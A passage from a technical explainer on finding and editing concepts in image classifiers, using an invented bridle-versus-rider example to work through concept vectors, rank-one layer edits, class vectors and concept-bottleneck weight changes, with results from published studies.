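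The example pictures can also mislead if someone has tampered with them. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023), Brown and Kvinge subtly changed the pictures that define a concept, without changing the classifier. Some changes stopped the standard analysis from finding that stripes mattered to "zebra", and others made it suggest that corgis mattered to "honeycomb". Changes designed for one network also worked on others. Ordinary random noise in the example pictures altered the results too, so the analysis can mislead even without tampering. Before relying on a bridle vector, an editor could rebuild it from noisier copies of the pictures and from a second collection, and check whether it still points the same way.

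### Separating the bridle from the rider

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong with bridles. Suppose that a layer has only three features, and that each concept adds a fixed amount to them:

- rider: (1, 0, 0)
- bridle: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- horse's body: (0, 0, 1)

Each vector has length 1, and a photograph's features are the sum of the vectors for the things it shows. The cosine between the rider and bridle vectors is 0.6, so a bridle changes the features partly as a rider would. The vector for the horse's body is perpendicular to both.

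Suppose a careless editor collects photographs of bridles, all of them on horses and nine in ten with a rider, and compares them with random photographs without horses or riders. The difference of means is the bridle vector plus the horse vector plus 0.9 times the rider vector, or (1.5, 0.8, 1). Its cosine with the true bridle vector is 0.78, only slightly higher than its cosine with the rider vector, 0.76.

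The editor's test would not reveal this. The threshold is halfway between the two means, at about 1.9. Ridden horses with bridles score 4.0 on the vector, led horses with bridles score 2.5 and the random photographs score 0, so the vector classifies all of them correctly. But a ridden horse without a bridle also scores 2.5, so the vector would wrongly classify it as having one.

Comparing bridled horses with unbridled ones removes the horse from the vector, but not the rider, because unbridled horses seldom have riders. To separate the bridle from the rider, the editor needs four groups of horse photographs. The table gives the mean features of each group.

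| | Bridle | No bridle |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | (1.6, 0.8, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| No rider | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Subtracting the right-hand column from the left gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) in both rows. The rider cancels in the first row and is absent from the second. The editor averages the two differences:

bridle vector = ½ × [(both − rider only) + (bridle only − neither)]

The rider vector comes from subtracting the bottom row from the top in the same way. The groups can differ in size because the calculation uses each group's mean. An editor who trains a probe instead should use equal numbers of images from each group, so that the presence of a rider doesn't help predict whether there is a bridle.

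Two of the groups take some work to fill. Photographs of people riding with only a rope around the horse's neck are scarce, and the editor may have to paint bridles out of ordinary ones. Painting leaves traces, so it makes sense to repaint a similar patch in the photographs that keep their bridles. In the group with bridles but no riders, any horse being led will usually have a person at its head. Some of the photographs with neither bridle nor rider should therefore show someone standing beside a loose horse, or the vector will partly encode handlers. The editor also has to decide whether a headcollar, the simpler headgear many horses wear when led, counts as a bridle.

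### Overlap from the pictures and overlap in the network

Even with the four groups, the cosine between the rider and bridle vectors is 0.6. The carelessly made bridle vector overlapped more with the rider vector because of the choice of photographs. The remaining overlap comes from the network itself, which responds to a bridle partly as it responds to a rider, even when no rider is in the photograph.

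Training can produce such overlap. Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks, each on a different set of simple pictures of coloured shapes. In the first set, colours and shapes varied independently, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive overlap. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the vectors overlapped slightly. In the third, red and triangles occurred only together, and the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same one. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two sources of overlap, because the random comparison pictures resembled the network's training pictures.

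The same study shows how an overlapping vector can mislead an editor. One class in the second set was "striped triangle", which has nothing to do with colour. The standard analysis suggested that red mattered to this class. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The red vector had picked up some of the effect of triangles. An editor who trusted the analysis would have tried to remove a cue that the network probably didn't use.

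Choosing the comparison pictures badly can also create overlap. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for medical signs such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" in a skin lesion classifier. When they used comparison pictures in which doctors had marked the sign as absent, vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. The pattern disappeared with random comparison pictures, and the researchers suspect that the opposite signs had shared a comparison set. That would explain the similarity, because if two vectors are both differences from the same mean, any peculiarity of that mean enters both and makes them look alike. The averages over the four groups avoid this problem. The peculiarities of any one group make the rider and bridle vectors more similar in some terms and less similar in others, and these effects cancel overall when the groups are equally noisy.

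The editor can find the source of an overlap by keeping the network fixed and changing the photographs. If the cosine falls when the four groups replace a casual collection, the difference was due to the photographs. If it stays about the same with fresh photographs in each group, the overlap is in the network. A cosine of 0.6 in a real layer is unlikely to be due to chance, since unrelated directions among thousands of features have cosines near 0.

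Erogullari and colleagues try to remove overlap between concept vectors by adding a penalty that pushes them towards being perpendicular. They tested it on photographs of celebrities' faces labelled for 40 attributes, where neckties and moustaches often appear together. In an image generator, moving along the ordinary "necktie" vector added a tie but also a moustache and glasses. Moving along the vector found with the penalty added mainly the tie. The generator could evidently draw a tie without a moustache, so at least some of the overlap had come from the labelled photographs.

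Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the vectors became almost perpendicular and could still be used to recognise their concepts about as well as before, on average. With a stronger penalty, recognition collapsed because the vectors, though perpendicular, no longer represented any particular concept. The effect also varied by concept, with "pale skin" becoming easier to recognise and "young" harder.

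If the overlap is in the network, a perpendicular vector can be used to detect a concept but not to add it accurately. In the example, the direction (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to the rider and gives 0.8 to any photograph with a bridle and 0 to any without, whether or not there is a rider. But a real bridle adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the features, so an editor who added (0, 1, 0) would be making a change that no photograph produces. Because of the overlap, removing the rider's direction also removes part of the bridle's vector.

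In the worst case, the true cosine is close to 1 and the network hardly distinguishes bridles from riders. An editor can test for this by building a bridle vector from ridden horses alone, with and without bridles, and then using it to score riderless horses, both led ones with bridles and loose ones without. The editor should compare the led and loose horses directly and not reuse the threshold from the ridden horses, because the rider raises all of their scores. In the example, that threshold is 1.1, midway between ridden horses with and without bridles. A led horse with a bridle scores 1.0, just below the threshold but far above a loose horse's 0. If led and loose horses score about the same, the vector isn't detecting bridles. If vectors from other layers also fail, the editor will probably have to train the network further on bridled horses without riders, or choose a different cue.

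## Editing a layer so that one concept is processed as another

Once an editor knows how the network represents a bridle, they can change one layer so that the network processes a bridle as it would a rider. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* does this with a method adapted from an earlier one for image generators.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* that changing a single layer can alter what a generator draws in every picture. In one demonstration, a user copied a rider's helmet onto the head of one generated horse and pointed out a few other horses' heads. After the edit, the generator drew hats on horses of many shapes and poses, although its training photographs contained no horses in hats.

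### Keys and values

A layer multiplies the features it receives by a grid of weights, W. In a convolutional network, it does this at every cell of a coarse map of the image. Bau and colleagues treat the layer as a memory that stores a value, v, for each key, k. The key is the set of features that enters the layer at a cell, and the value is the set that leaves it, so v = Wk. Similar things in different pictures produce similar keys, so changing the value for one key affects every picture that contains the corresponding thing.

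The editor starts with an exemplar, such as the police van on a road and the same van on snow. The editor runs the altered copy through the network and records the features that reach the chosen layer from the snowy cells as the new keys, k*. The editor then runs the original photograph through and records the layer's outputs at the same cells as the target values, v*. Without using class labels, the editor searches for new weights W' that make W'k* close to v*, so that snow going into the layer produces what road used to produce.

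For the horse rule, the key would come from a bridle and the target value from a rider.

### Solving for the new weights

Many different grids of weights would satisfy W'k* = v*, because a single key constrains only one direction in a layer that may have hundreds. Bau and colleagues choose the grid that least disturbs what the layer already does. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the keys the layer receives from ordinary pictures, and v₁, v₂ and so on the values that belong to them. They assume that the current weights already minimise the total squared error over these pairs. The new weights should minimise the same error while meeting the new requirement:

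minimise Σ ‖vᵢ − W'kᵢ‖², subject to W'k* = v*

The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, turns this into an equation with an unknown column of numbers, Λ:

W'C = WC + Λk*ᵀ, where C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

The symbol ᵀ means that a column is written as a row. Each entry of C multiplies two features together and adds up the results over all the ordinary keys, so C records which features tend to be active together and how strongly. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the edit:

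W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The change is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. The row determines which inputs the edit responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output. If the layer only multiplies by W, the requirement W'k* = v* fixes the column:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The inverse of C limits the edit's effect on other concepts. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k. In directions that ordinary keys use heavily, C is large and C⁻¹ is small, so the edit uses those directions little. If bridles and riders share some features and riders are common, the edit will rely mainly on the part of the bridle's key that riders lack. Of all the changes that give the new key exactly its target output, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the keys counted in C.

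The classifier version makes one adjustment. An exemplar usually covers several cells with slightly different keys, so the method replaces k* in the update with d, the top eigenvector of those keys. This is the single direction that accounts for most of them:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

With only one key, d points along k*, and the formula is the same as before. The researchers computed C from the keys of every image in the test set.

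After the multiplication, a real layer also rescales the results and sets negative numbers to zero, so no formula gives Λ directly. The researchers therefore kept the row C⁻¹d fixed and searched for Λ by gradient descent, in 10,000 to 80,000 steps. An edit took a little over a minute on a single graphics card.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 need another precaution because they group layers into blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. If an editor changes a layer in the middle of a block, the unedited input still passes through the skip connection and can weaken or cancel the edit. The researchers therefore edited only the last layer of a block and tried to make the sum of that layer's output and the skip connection's contribution match the target. For example, if the target is (1, 0) and the skip connection adds (0.6, 0.8), the search can make the layer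 itself produce (0.4, −0.8).

### The bridle and the rider in numbers

The invented vectors for the rider and the bridle show how much the edit depends on C. Without the third feature, which neither uses, the rider's key is (1, 0) and the bridle's is (0.6, 0.8). Let W be the identity matrix, which passes features through unchanged. The rider's output is then also (1, 0), which is the target output for the bridle.

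Suppose the later layers compute the horse score by weighting these two features by 3 and −2.25. A rider adds 3 points, and a bridle adds 3 × 0.6 − 2.25 × 0.8 = 0, as in the original horse formula.

The simplest edit ignores the ordinary keys by setting C to the identity as well. *SALVE* (2025) uses this version on the last layer of a ResNet-18 to suppress a class, setting the target for its score to a large negative number such as −10. For the bridle, the gap between the target and the current output is (0.4, −0.8). Multiplying this column by the bridle's key and adding the result to W gives [[1.24, 0.32], [−0.48, 0.36]], where each inner bracket is a row. The bridle now comes out as (1, 0), as intended. But the rider's key overlaps with the bridle's, so the rider comes out as (1.24, −0.48) and adds 4.8 points to the horse score instead of 3, which strengthens the cue the editor wanted to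 remove.

Now suppose C is computed from one rider and one bridle. Then C = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and C⁻¹k* = (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to the rider's key. The new weights are [[1, 0.5], [0, 0]]. The bridle's output is again (1, 0), and the rider's output is unchanged. Riders therefore affect the classifier's decision as much as before, which is what the method is designed to ensure.

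A full swap also requires the rider's key to produce (0, 0). Bau and colleagues' method can change several keys at once, with one row of the form C⁻¹k* for each. In this small example, the two requirements leave only one possible grid, [[0, 1.25], [0, 0]].

| Edit | New weights | Output for bridle | Output for rider | Points from bridle | Points from rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
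| Bridle to rider, C the identity | [[1.24, 0.32], [−0.48, 0.36]] | (1, 0) | (1.24, −0.48) | 3 | 4.8 |
| Bridle to rider, C protecting the rider | [[1, 0.5], [0, 0]] | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Bridle to rider and rider to zero | [[0, 1.25], [0, 0]] | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The protection is perfect here only because the layer has as many features as there are concepts. Suppose that saddles also occur, with the key (0, 1). If C is computed from one rider, one bridle and one saddle, C⁻¹k* points along the bridle's key again, and the rider's output moves to (1.24, −0.48), as it would if C were the identity. If C is computed from a hundred riders for each bridle and saddle, the rider's output barely moves, to about (1.00, −0.01), but the saddle's output changes from (0, 1) to about (0.50, 0.01), which is roughly half the rider's original output.

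Real layers have hundreds of features, but they also handle many concepts, so C can only keep the disturbance small overall. It gives little protection to a concept that is rare in the photographs used to compute it. An editor should therefore compute C from pictures like those the classifier will be used on.

### Snow on the road and "iPod" on a teapot

The 2021 researchers first tried their method on a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, using the police van as the only exemplar. They tested the edit on Flickr photographs of seven other classes on snowy roads, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. Each class had about 20 photographs, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit reduced the error rate across several of these classes. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar brought no improvement, whether it changed one layer or that layer and all later ones.

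The edit could have harmed classes for which snow is useful evidence, such as "ski". To check, the researchers tested the network on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. It classified 92.27% of them correctly before the edit and 91.05% afterwards, a difference of three images.

The second test concerned a weakness of CLIP, which can mistake a household object for an iPod if someone attaches a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. The researchers photographed six objects, including a teapot, a mug and a vase, with and without such a label. They then edited the network to treat the word as a blank patch. A single exemplar was enough to correct every error the labels had caused, even when that exemplar was an ImageNet picture of a can opener with "iPod" typed onto it.

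Fine-tuning the chosen layer and all later ones also corrected most of the errors, but it made the network associate the word "iPod" with "teapot", the class of the training example. It also made the network worse at recognising real iPods. Fine-tuning, unlike the layer edit, needs a label for its example, and when every example has the same label, the network can easily reduce its training error by raising the score for that label.

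To remove the rider in the same way, an editor would use as the target the layer's output for the same picture with the rider painted out. This is more practical than a target of zero, because a layer rarely outputs zeros for an empty part of a picture.

Six objects and some 130 vehicle photographs make a small test, and the researchers built a larger one from altered photographs.

### Whether an edit carries over to other classes

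The larger test used the repainting program that had shown which concepts the ImageNet classifiers relied on. The researchers repainted one concept at a time in photographs from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes, for example by making wheels wooden or roads snowy. They edited a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 for Places365.

For each combination of concept and texture, they picked one class at random and took three or ten exemplars from it. They then tested the edited network on other repainted photographs from that class and from other classes. For example, an edit made using only cars with wooden wheels should also work on scooters with wooden wheels. Some tests used different samples of the texture, such as another kind of wood.

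They measured success by the percentage of errors corrected:

errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after the edit) / errors before the edit

The researchers counted only photographs that the network classified correctly before repainting. If repainting causes 40 errors and the edit reduces them to 30, the edit has corrected 25% of them. If the edit instead raises the number to 50, the result is −25%. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and training settings using a separate set of photographs, and discarded any settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%.

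Editing with only three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points in classes other than the one that supplied the exemplars. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class that supplied them but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the other classes. Using more exemplars, or allowing a larger loss of overall accuracy, often made fine-tuning's results in those other classes worse.

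In one variation of their method, the researchers let the weights change freely instead of restricting them to a rank-one change. This edit corrected fewer errors in all classes, presumably because the network overfitted the few exemplars. Bau and colleagues had found that in the generators, the restriction mainly limits unintended changes. They replaced the domes of churches with spires and measured visible changes elsewhere in the pictures on a scale where 0 means no difference. The restricted edit scored 0.02, free changes to the same layer scored 0.29, and fine-tuning the whole network scored 0.36. The restricted edit also changed 92% of the dome pixels, compared with 41% for fine-tuning.

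Matching the whole altered picture to the original worked better than matching only the marked region, which was a less expected result. The researchers suggest that the unaltered parts of the picture help preserve the rest of the layer's behaviour. They used whole-picture matching for the snow and "iPod" edits.

The choice of test cases favours concepts that matter to several classes without defining any of them. The researchers kept only concepts that, when repainted, lowered accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes. They also removed by hand any pair in which the concept is essential to the class, such as "dog" for "poodle" or "person" for "suit". By that standard, they could have included a rider for the class "horse" but would probably have left out the horse's head. The results therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if an editor replaced the rider with a part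 of the horse.

The errors-corrected measure shows whether the network has learned to treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones. It doesn't measure the removal of an old cue.

### Removing a cue with the same edit

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (March 2026), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues used rank-one edits to remove cues and measured how well this worked. They added a pattern to some training pictures of one class, so that the network learned to rely on it. For the edit, they took the key from a picture with the pattern and the target value from the same picture without it. They also edited a skin lesion classifier that had learned to rely on coloured patches, which appear next to some harmless lesions in a public collection of medical photographs.

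The table gives each network's accuracy on pictures of the class with the cue minus its accuracy on those without it, in percentage points. The difference should be about 0 for a network that doesn't use the cue. Fine-tuning used 20 cleaned pictures, while the edits used one for the first two collections and ten for the skin lesions.

| Pictures | Before | Fine-tuning | Edit to the last layer | Edit to a chosen layer |
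|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small everyday pictures) | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 10.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Skin lesions | 26.0 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

For the skin lesions, the edit closed the accuracy gap by stopping the network from using the patch as a cue. Accuracy on harmless lesions with a patch fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on those without one stayed at about 61%, so the network did not get any better at recognising lesions by their own appearance.

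Studies disagree about which layer to edit, hence the "chosen layer" in the last column. In the 2021 tests on a VGG16, edits to later layers consistently worked better. Yang and colleagues found that no single layer was always best, so they estimate which layer contributes most to the problem for each pair of pictures, and repeat the estimate as the network changes. In vision transformers, the best layers to edit may be further from the end. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned different groups of layers to correct a network that mistook volleyballs for basketballs. Changing the eighth to tenth of its twelve blocks gave the best balance between correcting similar errors and leaving other predictions unchanged.

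The 2026 study also warns that C protects existing behaviour less well if the new concept is missing from the pictures used to compute it. It argues that C does not capture the part of the new key that no counted key shares, so the update cannot fully separate the new key from the old ones. This seems too pessimistic for the keys that C does count, because changing how the layer treats a direction they don't use doesn't change their outputs. The risk is greater for pictures the classifier processes later, whose keys may use that direction but weren't counted in C. Someone editing the bridle concept can reduce this risk by including many pictures of bridled horses, saddles and other tack when computing C.

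### Two remappings at once

A full swap changes the values for two keys, and the closest published test of this comes from geology. *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing* (Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues, 2023) applied the 2021 method to a network that outlines archaeocyathids, extinct reef-building sponges, in photographs of sliced rock. The team had only ten labelled photographs, each of which took about two hours to label. The network often misclassified other fossils as archaeocyathids and missed archaeocyathids filled with red mud.

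To correct the first fault, the researchers edited the network to treat everything except the sponges as red mud. They tested it on 215 sponges in four photographs. Precision, the share of outlined pixels that belonged to a sponge, rose from 0.86 to between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on which photograph they used for the edit. But recall, the share of sponge pixels that the network found, fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.65. They accepted the lower recall because false outlines would spoil their three-dimensional models of the reef.

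To correct the second fault, the researchers edited the network to treat every sponge as if it had the porous texture that the network recognised best. This didn't help, although the network had drawn better outlines when they painted that texture into the photographs. Repainting the background as mud had also improved both precision and recall, but the corresponding edit improved only precision. A successful counterfactual test therefore doesn't guarantee that the matching edit will work. The researchers suspect that the texture edit failed because the sponges and the porous texture look too much alike.

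Making both edits in sequence gave roughly the same result as making only the last one. Making them at the same time was worse than making either alone. Precision fell to between 0.76 and 0.82, and the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, which is 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.63 to between 0.41 and 0.48.

The horse example shows one way a later edit can undo an earlier one. Suppose the editor first sends the rider to zero and then the bridle to (1, 0). If C counts riders and bridles, the second edit leaves the first intact and the result is the full swap. If C is the identity, the second edit changes the rider's output from (0, 0) to (0.6, −0.48), and riders count again. It is unclear whether this happened with the fossils. Bau and colleagues made three successive edits to a generator of church pictures, removing watermarks, adding crowds and growing trees from towers, and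 the later edits did not visibly undo the earlier ones.

Anyone making the swap should measure the effects of both the rider and the bridle after the final edit, even if each change worked on its own. The fossil network was trained on only six photographs, so its results may not carry over to a classifier trained on thousands of horse photographs.

### Class vectors

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, change the features of one class at a time. Their class vector is the difference that training has made to the average features of a class just before the classification head:

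class vector = (average features after training) − (average features before training)

One method for handling snow computes one class vector from snowy pictures of an object and another from ordinary pictures of it. The difference between these vectors is an estimate of how snow changes the features, and subtracting it should leave only the object's features. There are two ways to apply this correction. One is to apply it to the features each time the network runs, but only if they are similar enough to the class average. The other is to train a small part of the network, near its end, to produce the corrected features itself.

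They tested both on the snow photographs and on pictures with "iPod" written on them, using three sizes of vision transformer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. They credit "direct matching" to the 2021 paper and describe it as training the network to match each altered picture to the target features, so it may not be the rank-one edit.

| Method | Snow, ViT-B/16 | Snow, ViT-B/32 | Snow, ViT-L/14 | "iPod", ViT-B/16 | "iPod", ViT-B/32 | "iPod", ViT-L/14 |
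|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 76.7 | 38.9 |
| Retraining on the same few pictures | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 98.8 |
| Direct matching | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Class vector, added at run time | 69.7 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 93.3 |
| Class vector, trained into the weights | 72.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 93.3 |

The trained version did best in five of the six columns. On snow, it beat direct matching by less than four points, while its accuracy varied between the seven classes with a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points, so the ranking of those two methods is uncertain. Random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy on snow to between 16% and 50%, which shows that the direction of the correction matters. Retraining caught up once it used more than about 35% of the available pictures.

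Class vectors are poorly suited to a concept swap. At run time, the method adds the same correction to every picture that resembles the class, whether or not it contains the concept. That works when every test picture contains snow. But adding a fixed "bridle" correction to all horse pictures would raise the scores of bridled and unbridled horses alike, so the bridle would not become a cue. The trained version has a similar limitation, because it pulls all pictures of a class towards the same target. The layer edit responds to a key, so it acts only where something like a bridle appears.

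### Language models as editors

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could make rank-one edits without a person working out the formula. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave five language models access to the weights of image classifiers. One task was to move a concept, such as a species of bird, from one class to another. The language models could inspect how the network responded to five examples of the concept and 64 other images whose labels should stay the same, but they could not see the images themselves. They could make at most eight edits.

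The two strongest editors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always changed the final layer. Opus's changes to that layer were nearly all rank-one, and usually close to this form:

W' = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

Here d is the difference between the average features of the examples and those of the other images, and β sets the size of the change. The column e_t − e_y adds the change to the weights of the new class and subtracts it from those of the old one. This column has the same role as Λ, but the formula has no C to protect other concepts.

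Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit by its success rate minus its rate of side effects, so a perfect edit scores 1. On ordinary networks, Astra averaged 0.63 and Opus 0.60 across this task and two kinds of error correction. When the researchers simulated such edits during training, the averages rose to 0.74 and 0.72. This training helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. For one vision transformer that classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, it raised Opus's score from 0.33 to 0.76.

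With every kind of training, the edits still lowered the networks' overall accuracy by three to four percentage points. The first edit usually achieved most of the final score, but with Opus it lowered accuracy by about ten points, some of which later edits recovered. The 2021 edits reduced accuracy far less, though the researchers had discarded any settings that exceeded the 0.25% limit. The language models also had much less information about what to preserve, because they worked from 64 images, whereas the 2021 researchers had computed C from an entire test set.

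## Moving a class's weight from one concept to another

A remapping edit affects every class whose score depends on the edited layer. To change only the horse rule, an editor can leave the earlier layers unchanged and edit the last step, where the network combines its features into a horse score. If that step works on named concepts, the editor can make the swap by changing two weights.

### From features to a table of weights

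A post-hoc concept bottleneck, the design Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the final layer of a trained network. It needs a concept vector for each concept on a list. The researchers got theirs either from CLIP or from probes trained on 50 pairs of pictures. For an image x with features g(x), the score for concept i is

sᵢ = g(x) · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is the concept vector and ‖vᵢ‖ its length. This projects the features onto the vector, and the score is 1 when the features equal the vector exactly. A new linear layer then computes each class score from the concept scores:

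class score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + constant

Training sets the weights w from the ordinary class labels, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The network and the concept vectors stay fixed. If the concept list doesn't include "bridle", the editor can add its vector with a weight of zero for every class. This doesn't change the classifier's output until the editor raises the bridle weight for "horse".

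The conversion can reduce accuracy. With 170 concepts, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.1% to 52.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. A skin lesion classifier lost very little accuracy with only eight concepts, all signs that dermatologists use.

### Pruning a known cue in ten scenarios

The researchers tested weight edits on MetaShift, a collection that groups photographs of a subject by what else appears in them. In each of ten scenarios, a classifier with five classes learned one class from photographs that all contained the same additional object or animal, such as beds with dogs. The test photographs showed that class with a different one, such as beds with cats.

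Knowing which concept was misleading, the researchers compared three remedies. Pruning sets the concept's weight for that class to zero. Pruning with rescaling also enlarges the positive weights that remain, so that they add up to the old total:

new weight = old weight × (1 + pruned weight / sum of remaining positive weights)

The third remedy, fine-tuning on photographs like those in the test, shows what an editor could achieve with the right data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and its second row is for a version with an extra part called the residual.

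| Model | No edit | Pruning | Pruning and rescaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Concept bottleneck with residual | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Pruning alone raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy in five scenarios and lowered it in three. With rescaling, accuracy rose in eight scenarios and fell in none. Accuracy on cars that had appeared with cats in training rose from 62% to 84%, matching fine-tuning. Accuracy on beds that had appeared with dogs stayed at 76%, while fine-tuning reached 92%.

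These figures appear to cover only the affected class, with 36 to 50 test photographs per scenario. Rescaling raises that class's score for any picture that shows the remaining concepts, including pictures of other things, so lower accuracy on other classes may have offset some of the gain.

Rescaling is the closest this test comes to a swap, but it can't give weight to a concept that has none, because it distributes the freed weight in proportion to the concepts' existing weights. In the invented formula, pruning the rider and rescaling gives the horse's body a weight of 2 × (1 + 3/2) = 5 and leaves the bridle at 0. That would suit someone who wants the horse itself to count.

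### When part of the score bypasses the concepts

The residual is a second linear layer that works on the original features:

class score = score from the concepts + r · g(x) + constant

The researchers fix the concept weights, then train r to make up for what the concepts miss. Training r brought accuracy back to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100.

The residual, r, also weakens the edits. Training fits r to the same biased photographs, so if riders help predict horses there, r can use them too. Suppose a rider adds 3 points to the horse score, 2 through the rider concept's weight and 1 through the residual. Pruning the concept weight removes the 2 points but leaves the 1, which doesn't appear in the table of weights. In the ten scenarios, pruning with rescaling gained about 9 points without the residual and about 6 with it.

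The loss doesn't always occur. In the user study on pruning, the average gain was 9.4 points with the residual and 9.9 without it. Those models used CLIP's concepts, which had given higher accuracy on the CIFAR datasets than the 170 picture-based concepts, so the residual may have had less to make up for.

### Ten weights out of 4.5 million

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a bottleneck for all 1,000 ImageNet classes without labelling any concepts. They used the language model GPT-3 to list the important features of each class, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. After filtering the list, they trained a layer with one output per concept, so that each output rose and fell with CLIP's score for the concept's name. A final layer then computed the class scores.

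With 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, the final layer had about 4.5 million weights, of which 34,550 were nonzero. The model was 72% accurate, compared with 76% for the original network.

The researchers then looked for mistakes in which the concept scores seemed right but the weights favoured the wrong class. One photograph of a hamper came out as "shopping basket". Hampers are more often woven, so the researchers chose the concept "made of rope or string", raised its weight for "hamper" by Δ and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount:

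Δ = (lead of the wrong class + safety margin) / (2 × concept score)

If the wrong class leads by 1.0, the margin is 0.2 and the concept score is 3, then Δ is 0.2.

Five such edits changed ten weights. They corrected 38 predictions and made 17 others wrong, which raised overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Measured against the 500 validation photographs of the ten classes involved, the gain is 4.2 points. But the researchers chose edits that helped and reported the gain on the same validation photographs, so it would probably be smaller on new ones.

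Each edit moved one concept's weight from one class to another. A concept swap moves weight between two concepts within one class. This is just as easy to do, but the experiment didn't test it.

The editor would still have to adjust the weight to the range of each concept's score, even though Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training pictures. Suppose raw scores are 1 for a concept that is present and 0 for one that is absent. If riders appear in 10% of the training pictures and bridles in 1%, the presence of a rider raises its standardised score by 3.3 and the presence of a bridle raises its score by 10, so with the same weight a bridle changes the class's score three times as much as a rider does.

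The bridle must also be on the list of concepts. For CIFAR-10, which includes horses, one of the filters removed "a bit", probably the metal mouthpiece of a bridle, because CLIP didn't respond strongly to it in any of the training pictures. Adding a missing concept means retraining both the concept layer and the final layer. Even when a concept is on the list, its output may not match its name. Raters who saw the ten pictures that most activated each output agreed 76% of the time that the concept's name described the pictures.

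### The calculation for an ordinary final layer

An editor can also make the swap without a bottleneck. In an ordinary final layer, a concept that adds v to the features adds w · v to the class score, where w is the list of weights for the class. The invented vectors are again (1, 0, 0) for the rider, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the bridle and (0, 0, 1) for the horse's body. Suppose the horse weights are (2, 0, 1). Then:

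- a rider adds 2 points
- a bridle adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points
- the horse's body adds 1 point

The bridle counts only because its vector overlaps with the rider's. The editor wants the rider to add 0, the bridle 2 and the body 1. The obvious method is to subtract the rider's contribution from the weights, which is twice its vector, and add twice the bridle's vector:

(2, 0, 1) − 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 1)

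The bridle now adds 0.72 + 1.28 = 2 points, as intended, but the rider still adds 1.2 because adding the bridle's vector restored part of the rider's contribution.

Solving for all three requirements avoids this. The rider's effect is the first weight, so that weight must be 0. The bridle then adds 0.8 times the second weight, and that weight must be 2.5. The resulting weights are (0, 2.5, 1).

The same mistake can happen in a post-hoc bottleneck. If its concept vectors are the three above, table entries of 2 for the rider, 0 for the bridle and 1 for the body are equivalent to the weights (2, 0, 1). Exchanging the first two entries gives the weights (1.2, 1.6, 1). A rider still affects the class score even though its entry is now zero, because it raises the bridle's concept score by 0.6. The correct entries are −1.875 for the rider, 3.125 for the bridle and 1 for the body.

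A simple exchange removes the rider's influence if the bridle's concept score does not depend on riders, as with the vector (0, 1, 0). The editor then only has to set the bridle's weight to suit the scale of its score.

### The general rule for overlapping concepts

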